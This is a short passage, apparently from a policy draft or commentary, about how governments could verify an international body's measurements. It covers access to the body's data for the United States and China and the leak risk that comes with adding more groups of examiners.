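A closed list would not help governments that cannot check the body's measurements, for example when it reports that g has risen from 3 to 16. The later draft solves this for the United States and China by giving them everything the body collects. Other states could jointly fund a separate group of examiners with the same access, though each added group would make a leak of dangerous methods more likely.
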